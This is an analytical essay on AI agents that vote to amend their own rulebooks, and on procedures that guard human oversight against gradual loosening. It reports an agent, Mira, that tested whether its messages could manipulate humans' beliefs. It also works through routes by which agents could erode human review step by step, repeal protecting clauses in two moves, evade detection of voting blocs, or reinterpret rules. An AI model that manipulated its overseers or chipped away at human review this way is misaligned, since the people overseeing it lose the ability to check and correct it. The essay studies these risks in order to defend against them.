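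According to the company's post, at least one agent, Mira, began treating the humans as experimental subjects and tested whether public messages could influence what they believed. The post doesn't report whether this worked. Although the experiment wasn't an amendment, it matters for oversight because humans who decide whether to restore a safeguard might rely on messages from the agents they are supposed to check.

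### Rules by vote and rules by search

In the simulated towns, nobody tested whether the new articles made the agents' lives better. *Internal vs. External* tests this in simpler games by comparing groups that vote on their own rules with groups that receive a fixed set found by a search program. Six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, play one of three games, in which they gather materials on a grid, contribute to a shared fund, or trade. Every ten turns, a program eliminates the agent with the worst results.

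The voting groups start with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent may propose up to two amendments, which pass by simple majority. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes the search that produces the fixed rules. A language model rewrites a constitution, a simulation tests it on a group of agents, and the program keeps the best versions for further rewriting. The search runs for 30 rounds on three separate populations of constitutions, which occasionally exchange their best members.

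The search tended to find short, specific instructions. In an earlier version of the grid game, Kumar and colleagues compared groups given the evolved rules with groups told to be helpful, harmless and honest. The first scored 0.556 and the second 0.249, out of a maximum of about 0.6. One of the most useful evolved rules told agents to deposit materials as soon as they had them.

In two of the three games, the evolved rules also scored higher than rules the agents had voted on. In the grid game they scored 0.458 on average, compared with 0.319 for the voted rules. In the shared-fund game the scores were 0.472 and 0.376. In the trading game, neither kind of rule clearly improved on having no rules.

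A search would not necessarily protect human oversight better than a vote. The score rises with productivity and survival and falls with conflict, but it doesn't include whether humans can see or stop what the agents do. If human review slowed the agents down, the search would tend to drop it. To prevent that, the designers would have to include oversight in the score or make the safeguard something the search can't change.

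### Penalties without an enforcer

In the shared-fund game, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally. If all six players contribute everything, each gets 15 tokens. If one player contributes nothing and the other five contribute everything, that player gets 22.5 and the others get 12.5 each. Players can also spend a token to take three from someone else.

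The search produced one rule telling agents to contribute all ten tokens and another telling them to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less. *Internal vs. External* reports that none of 30 voting groups proposed such a punishment rule. It suggests that self-governing groups are reluctant to make rules that punish their own members.

That explanation fits the evidence poorly. "Punishment" here means only paying to harm another agent. By the paper's count, 29 of the 30 groups adopted some other kind of penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. The trading game also had no punishment action, so ten of the groups had no obvious way to punish in this sense. A simpler explanation is that the search could try many sets of rules and see their scores, and its instructions stated the cost and effect of punishment, while the voting groups had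 only a few rounds to learn from their own results.

It is also unclear how much punishment helped. According to the paper, no agent in the shared-fund game ever spent a token on it. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the instruction to contribute ten tokens may have worked without it. However, groups with no rules scored lower than groups with the evolved rules even when the multiplier was 1. At that multiplier, contributions move tokens between players without changing the total, so every group should end up equally rich unless its members destroy wealth. Either some agents did punish others, despite what the paper says, or they lost wealth in a way that it doesn't describe.

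A more basic problem was that nothing enforced the voting groups' penalties. Their rules often said that the overseer or the system would deduct resources automatically, but the software didn't do this. The agents read the rules and decided whether to follow them. A company's agents could make the same mistake with human review. They might vote for a strict requirement and a penalty for ignoring it, while the payment software still accepted transactions that no human had seen. The safeguard would then depend on the agents' goodwill, and an amendment to remove it would change very little.

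### Softening a rule by amendment

*Internal vs. External* prints the final rules of one voting group from each game. All three contain signs that agents had softened an earlier requirement. The grid-game group had begun with a minimum contribution and a penalty for missing it. By the end, its rules included the following changes:

- The penalty was 5 per cent of an agent's share of resources, down from 10 per cent.
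- Agents could claim up to two exemptions in each period if they came close to the minimum.
- An agent penalised twice in a row received a one-time bonus of 7 per cent.
- Agents below the minimum could share a fund holding 12 per cent of all resources.

Each change has a reasonable purpose, since a struggling agent may need help to recover. Together they nearly cancel the penalty, and might reward an agent for missing the minimum. If six agents have equal shares, an agent that takes a 5 per cent cut loses less than 1 per cent of the group's total resources. If it is the only agent below the minimum, it can then claim a fund worth 12 per cent. The minimum is still the first rule in the constitution, and no one proposed abolishing it.

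This is probably the closest published example of AI voters gradually weakening a rule they had made themselves. It shows such changes accumulating in only one group, and we can't tell from the final text whether one softening made the next easier to pass. There is also no evidence that the weakening did any harm. The group had the best score of the ten voting groups in the grid game, which is why its rules appear in the paper, and no software ever moved the resources the rules promised.

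If the five cuts to human review followed the same pattern, the rulebook might still open by stating that humans review every consequential action, with the exceptions appearing later under headings about efficiency or fairness. An observer who checked only that the original article was still there would wrongly conclude that human review had not changed.

### When the payoff changes

The evolved rules for the shared fund worked well under the conditions in which the search had found them. *Internal vs. External* then lowered the multiplier while keeping those rules fixed. The voting groups could see the new multiplier and write their rules to suit it.

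| Multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Fixed evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At 0.75, contributing reduces total wealth. If every agent contributes all ten of its tokens, each gets back only 7.5. The evolved rules still called for full contribution, and the groups using them went from the best result to the worst. Their score looks steady because it compares their earnings with what full contribution would bring, and both had fallen by half. The voting groups did best at 0.75, although their small lead over groups with no rules might be due to chance.

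Oversight safeguards can become outdated in a similar way. A rule that a human must review every action may work for 1,000 actions a day but fail for 100,000, when reviewers have time only to click through the queue. Someone has to be able to update such a rule, because freezing it permanently could leave humans with a safeguard that remains in force but catches very little.

Whether the agents should do so depends on who gains from the rule. In the shared-fund game, the voters themselves benefit from good rules and suffer from bad ones, so voting pushes the rules towards what works for the group. Human review delays the agents, while most of the protection goes to humans. Agents that cared only about their own results would treat review like a contribution at a multiplier of 0.75 and would sensibly get rid of it. Agents that care about the humans might keep it, but these games don't test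 that.

*Internal vs. External* suggests combining the two methods by giving agents an evolved constitution that they may then amend. Agents could vote on the punishment rule, and it would be useful to measure how long the rule survived. An experimenter could have software apply the rule automatically in some groups and let it depend on each agent's willingness to pay in others. If agents repealed the rule mainly when it had a real effect, that would be a warning for human oversight.

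### Other simulations and deployed agents

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave language models legal dilemmas and had them propose rules, defend them and vote on one another's proposals. The voting patterns can show which agents support each other and whether they return favours, which is relevant to how agents might form alliances against a safeguard. Hota and Jokinen did not design the simulation to follow one safeguard through a long series of amendments.

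In *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), Srinivasan and Patapati gave agents invented personalities and hidden aims, then had them debate, pass laws and hold elections under different institutions. They report that a written charter and mediated debate together reduced the agents' attempts to hold on to power at the public's expense. Comparisons like this could show which procedures protect a safeguard, but agents playing ambitious politicians may behave differently from agents doing routine work such as processing refunds.

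There is very little evidence from outside simulations. There is no known published case of a deployed group of agents reducing human oversight by amending its own rules. Posts by people who run groups of agents would be weak evidence, since the writers choose which episodes to describe and rarely publish a full record of proposals and votes. The lack of published cases isn't very reassuring, because few companies are likely to have given agents a binding vote on their own rules, and a company whose agents had voted to weaken human review might not notice or might not want to announce it.

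## Procedures proposed against cumulative loosening

A rulebook for AI agents can include procedures that make a gradual loss of oversight less likely. Most of the proposed procedures come from constitutional law, and each counters some of the mechanisms that could cause a slippery slope.

| Procedure | What it would interrupt |
|---|---|
| Judging each amendment against the original safeguard | Small-change tolerance from a moving baseline |
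| Previews of deferred and combined effects | Approval of changes that have no visible effect on the day of the vote |
| Expiry dates | Trust in a rule merely because it is in force, and credit it didn't earn |
| A lower threshold for restoring a safeguard | Slopes in which a supermajority rule locks in the last step |
| Ratification by humans | Errors that all the agents share, and changes in who may vote |
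| Clauses that agents can't amend | Any route to the forbidden step that runs through a vote |

No known experiment tests any of these procedures on AI voters that loosen an oversight safeguard over several votes. The case for them rests on the arithmetic of voting, legal history and a few related experiments.

### Measuring from the original rule

Whitman and Rizzo list "reframing of the status quo" as one of the processes that drive slippery slopes. In this process, each new rule becomes the baseline for the next. A rulebook can counter this by requiring every ballot to compare the amendment with the original safeguard. The ballot for the second of the five amendments would state that it cuts daily reviews from 600 to 360 and that the original rule required 1,000. An agent that joined after the first amendment would then know how far the rule had already moved.

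A stricter version bases the threshold on the total cut in reviews. For example, an amendment might need seven votes out of ten if it leaves at least half the original reviews in place, and nine otherwise. The exemption for cheap actions would still pass with seven votes, because it leaves 600 reviews. Counting silence as approval would leave 360, so it would need nine votes, as would all three later amendments. Splitting a large cut into smaller ones would not avoid the higher threshold, because the total would be the same.

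Comparison with the original rule works best for things people can count. An agent that sorts the requests changes which actions humans see as well as how many. Someone also has to decide how much reviewing a summary should count relative to reviewing the full record, and setting that value too high would hide part of the loss in oversight. Growth also complicates the comparison. If the company goes from 1,000 actions a day to 10,000, a minimum of 500 reviews drops from covering half of them to covering 5 per cent, while a minimum of half would require 5,000 reviews. The original rule may also have been too strict, in which case the comparison makes a sensible correction look extreme.

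### Fuller previews

A preview that tests an amendment only under today's conditions can't show effects that appear later. A better preview would replay a recorded month of actions under the original rulebook, the current rulebook, and the current rulebook with the amendment added. It would then repeat the test on a hypothetical day when 5,000 requests are waiting for a human. Voters would see how many actions reached a person in each case, who selected those actions, and what the person was able to read.

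Replaying past actions under the whole amended rulebook would reveal some combined effects that a summary of one amendment would miss, but it assumes that agents behave as they did before. Suppose an earlier amendment exempts low-scoring actions from review, and a new one lets agents score their own actions. A replay with the old scores would show no change. The test would also need to include a worst case, in which every agent gives itself the lowest score.

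Better information may not change many votes. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, most voters could describe a deferred removal in their own words, yet it remained far more popular than an immediate one. A fuller preview might therefore be most useful to humans who can reject the amendment.

### Expiry dates

An amendment with an expiry date, also called a sunset clause, lapses after a fixed period unless voters renew it. Supporters of the looser rule then have to win another vote, and voters can check whether the rule worked. The check is more informative if the amendment defines failure in advance, for example as more than two faults in a random sample of 50 exempted payments.

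An expiry date stops this slope only if it restores the original safeguard, not just the previous version of the text. In the assembly of three cautious, three thrifty and four pro-automation agents, suppose that the rule letting a risk scorer decide alone expires after a year. If the rulebook returns to human approval plus the scorer, the thrifty and pro-automation agents have the seven votes they need to renew the scorer-only rule. If it returns to human approval alone, renewal gets only four votes and fails.

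American surveillance law shows how weak an expiry date can be when the people voting on renewal want to keep the new rule. In 2001 Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times, and they lapsed in 2020. Congress may have reviewed the evidence and found most of the provisions useful, but renewal also had the advantage of looking like no change.

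Expiry dates also create work. An assembly that passed 1,000 amendments a year would soon vote on 1,000 renewals a year, and its members might approve them in bulk. An old rule can also take effect again before there are enough people to apply it. If all five amendments lapsed on the same day, the company would need to review 1,000 actions but might have enough reviewers for only 78.

### A lower threshold for going back

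In the same ten-agent assembly, the six agents that vote to restore human approval are one vote short of the required seven. If restoring a safeguard took only a simple majority, while loosening one still took seven votes, their six votes would be enough.

The same series of votes could then start again, though a waiting period after each restoration would slow it down. The lower threshold might also make it less risky for the cautious agents to support the first step, adding the scorer, because they could be more confident that the group could undo the second.

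A simple-majority threshold isn't always low enough to reverse a change. In Volokh's marijuana example, exactly 50 per cent of voters want to return to legal marijuana after the harsh ban passes, so a motion to restore it would fail even under a simple-majority rule. A vote to restore human approval also doesn't bring back reviewers the company has dismissed.

The rulebook also needs a narrow definition of "restore". If six votes were enough to pass any amendment that appeared to strengthen oversight, they would be enough to add the scorer, even though that step led to the human's removal. A safer definition covers only a return to the exact text of an earlier rule, which software can check.

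Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, argues that raising the voting threshold for every change makes the changes that do pass smaller. In the earlier example, ten agents' preferred numbers of daily reviews run from 100 to 1,000. If the current number is 1,000, a six-vote threshold allows a single cut to any number above 200. A seven-vote threshold allows a cut only to a number above 400, and a nine-vote threshold only to one above 800. A high threshold therefore blocks the large cuts that voters would notice most but still allows small ones.

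A higher voting threshold also gives little lasting protection if all the voters' views are moving the same way. Gilbert argues that entrenched law then becomes as unstable as ordinary law, only less popular. Suppose the number of reviews that each of the ten agents wants falls by 100 every year, and cuts come in steps of 100. Under a nine-vote rule, the requirement would settle at 900 in the first year, 800 in the second and 700 in the third. Under a six-vote rule, it would start at 600 and fall at the same speed. The higher threshold delays the decline by three years, which may be valuable, but doesn't stop it.

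### A presumption against small changes

Volokh suggests that voters who fear a later step could adopt a rebuttable presumption against even small changes in the field they care about. They would oppose a first step unless it had very large benefits or was very unlikely to lead to the later one. Most voters can't work out every possible consequence of a proposal, and he thinks a simple rule that is right 70 per cent of the time may serve them better than a careful method that takes too long to follow. They can also cite the presumption when others call them extremists for opposing something minor.

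The agents' rulebook or voting prompt could state that no amendment may loosen a safeguard without specified evidence, such as a trial with independent checks. In the fishery ballots, a note setting out due process deterred agents from removing a member more than a reminder that the member would die, so there is some reason to expect such a rule to have an effect. But agents that approve nearly everything might also decide that nearly every amendment had enough evidence. If they applied the rule strictly, they might reject an exemption for $5 refunds that would free reviewers to look at large payments.

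Volokh proposes two other ways to make a first step safer. One is to combine proposals from opposing sides so that neither side gains political momentum. For example, an amendment could both exempt small refunds and require reviewers to read the full record of every large payment. The other is to avoid strong equality rules that turn one exemption into many. If the rulebook lets the assembly treat similar agents differently for any plausible reason, the assembly can exempt one group without having to exempt the rest.

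### Humans outside the vote

Under human ratification, an amendment passed by the agents takes effect only if people outside the vote approve it. These people may notice errors that every copy of a model has missed. Ratification also limits what agents can achieve by copying themselves or deleting opponents, as long as the agents can't choose the ratifiers.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, go further and keep some rules away from the agents altogether. Their design is for agents that belong to different owners and work together. It separates three powers:

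- Agents make the rules for particular jobs, including budgets, deadlines and quality standards.
- Software carries out those rules, which take the form of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can read.
- Humans investigate problems and impose penalties, which fall on the human owner of the agent responsible.

Two kinds of contract rank above the job rules, and agents can change neither. Foundational contracts set the system's purpose and hard limits, and procedural contracts define how each power works. The Override Panel, which has at least five human members, can amend the constitution, freeze operations and order penalties. Members may not judge cases involving their own agents, and a member who misbehaves can be penalised by a two-thirds vote.

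Software checks each new job rule for its budget, the abilities it requires, whether it respects the three powers, and whether it is consistent with other tasks. Ruan and Zhang claim that this makes unconstitutional rules impossible, but that can be true only of what the software checks. Agents still set quality standards, and contested results are one reason work reaches a human. If agents lower those standards step by step, fewer results might be contested and fewer cases might reach a human, even if every change passes the checks.

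The system also looks for voting blocs by flagging agents that rank proposals in very similar ways. Copies of the same model might do this without colluding, so an assembly built on one model could trigger constant false alarms. Small groups that coordinate only on important votes could escape detection. Ruan and Zhang accept that the accountability process becomes a formality if the human adjudicators stop making competent decisions in good faith.

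AgentCity has no known completed evaluation. The April 2026 version describes experiments still in progress, with only small pilots finished. The main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four forms of governance, with ten runs of each, and would add 15 hostile agents halfway through. A program following fixed rules would stand in for the human adjudicators, so even a successful result would not show whether people could keep up.

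A human panel that ratifies amendments could struggle to keep up. The ten Claude agents in *Emergence World* made 58 proposals in 15 days, or about four a day, so a panel responsible for 50 such groups would receive nearly 200 a day. If its members caught harmful amendments as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, 13.6 per cent of the time, the probability that all five harmful amendments in a series would get past them would be 0.864⁵, or about 48 per cent. The testers' rate fell to 5 per cent late in a session, and at that rate the probability would be 77 per cent. Ratifiers might do better because they would have longer to consider each decision, but the calculation shows that human approval alone is not much protection.

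The panel could meet every three months and compare the whole rulebook with the original, which would reduce the number of decisions and show how the changes had accumulated. However, the panel would then judge the amendments as a package, and a popular one could carry a harmful one with it. Sending the panel only the amendments that affect oversight would also save time, but someone would have to identify them, and an amendment that lowers the voting threshold or redefines "routine" may affect oversight without mentioning human review.

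### Clauses that agents cannot amend

The strongest protection is to put a safeguard beyond amendment. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, and *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes it as ranging from provisional to permanent. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, makes some provisions permanent. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in lawmaking, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Other amendments need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

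Article 79(3) isn't listed among the provisions it protects. Read literally, it would let two thirds of both chambers repeal it and then amend Article 1. Most German constitutional lawyers reject this reading because it would make the ban almost pointless. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, a study of rules that authorise their own change, Suber (1990) assumes that a protecting clause is open to ordinary repeal unless it is itself protected. In the chapter *Omnipotence and Immutability*, Suber identifies the same two-step route in the United States. Under the US constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but nothing expressly protects that rule. Suber thinks the wording leaves open whether Americans could repeal it first.

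Agents could do the same. Suppose Article 1 of their rulebook requires human approval, and Article 9 forbids any amendment to Article 1. Seven agents vote to repeal Article 9, perhaps as part of a tidy-up. The human approval requirement stays in place until a month later, when seven vote to repeal Article 1. To prevent this, Article 9 must also forbid its own amendment or repeal.

Courts have sometimes enforced clauses that restrict their own repeal. The constitution of New South Wales required a referendum to abolish the upper house of parliament, and another to remove the referendum requirement. In 1931 the courts stopped parliament from doing both without referendums. In South Africa, a clause that protected voting rights against racial discrimination required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal. The courts blocked an attempt to repeal it by simple majority in 1952, but the government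 then packed parliament with supporters until it had two thirds. Self-protecting rules have the same weakness in an agent assembly that can add voters.

Suber concludes that law can't sustain an unchangeable rule, because courts and citizens may come to accept a change that the text forbids. In software, by contrast, agents' votes can't alter the program that enforces human approval if the agents lack access to it. The company's staff can still alter it, though, and the agents might persuade them to.

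### Erosion through interpretation

A clause can also lose much of its force without any change to its wording. In 1968 the German parliament amended the constitution to allow surveillance without telling the people affected, and to replace court review with review by a body chosen by parliament. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970, with three judges dissenting. The majority read Article 79(3) as a ban on abandoning the protected principles, which left parliament free to modify them. In 2004 the court upheld another amendment, which allowed the police to bug homes. Two dissenting judges said the task was no longer to resist the beginnings but to resist a bitter end, and they argued for a strict reading of Article 79(3).

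India's judges, by contrast, created a limit that the constitution doesn't state. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament could amend any article but could not destroy the constitution's basic structure. Parliament tried to remove this limit in 1976 with an amendment declaring its amending power unlimited. The court struck that down in 1980, reasoning that a body with limited power can't use it to make its power unlimited. Parliament therefore couldn't destroy the basic structure in two steps by removing the limit first.

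The Indian doctrine can cover threats that nobody thought to list, but it depends heavily on the judges. In 2015 the court struck down an amendment that parliament had passed almost unanimously. The amendment would have created a new commission to choose judges, whose appointments senior judges had largely controlled. An agent assembly would need a similar interpreter, and one that ran on the same model as the voters might share their mistakes.

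Making the text very hard to change may encourage reinterpretation. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes proposals to amend the American constitution as "dead on arrival", whatever their merits. Yet Prakash and Sunstein (2025), in *Radical Constitutional Change*, describe massive shifts in how Americans understand that constitution, as once unthinkable views enter the mainstream. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, notes that an outdated law may need a major change while entrenchment encourages only minor ones, which raises the question of whether judges should update the law by interpretation. Agents with a fixed rule that "a human reviews every payment" could similarly decide that a human has reviewed a payment by confirming that an automated check took place. To prevent this, a lock on the rule would have to cover its definitions and the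 software that applies it.

### What to put beyond amendment

A fixed rule can become harmful, as the evolved constitution did when the payoffs changed in the shared-fund game. This is a reason to lock very few rules. But a lock can also help good amendments pass. Volokh argues that firm rights reduce the slippery slope inefficiency by making modest rules safer to accept. If the ten agents' rulebook made the human approval requirement unamendable, the cautious agents could vote for the scorer without fear of losing that requirement later, provided they trusted the lock.

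A broader lock leaves the agents less room to improve the rules. A permanent requirement that humans approve every action would rule out even the exemption for cheap actions. A narrower clause could guarantee that humans may always read the full records, stop any agent and restore an earlier rulebook without the agents' consent. The agents could then adjust the number of reviews as conditions changed. They could still cut it from 1,000 to 78, but people could reverse the cut if they were paying enough attention.
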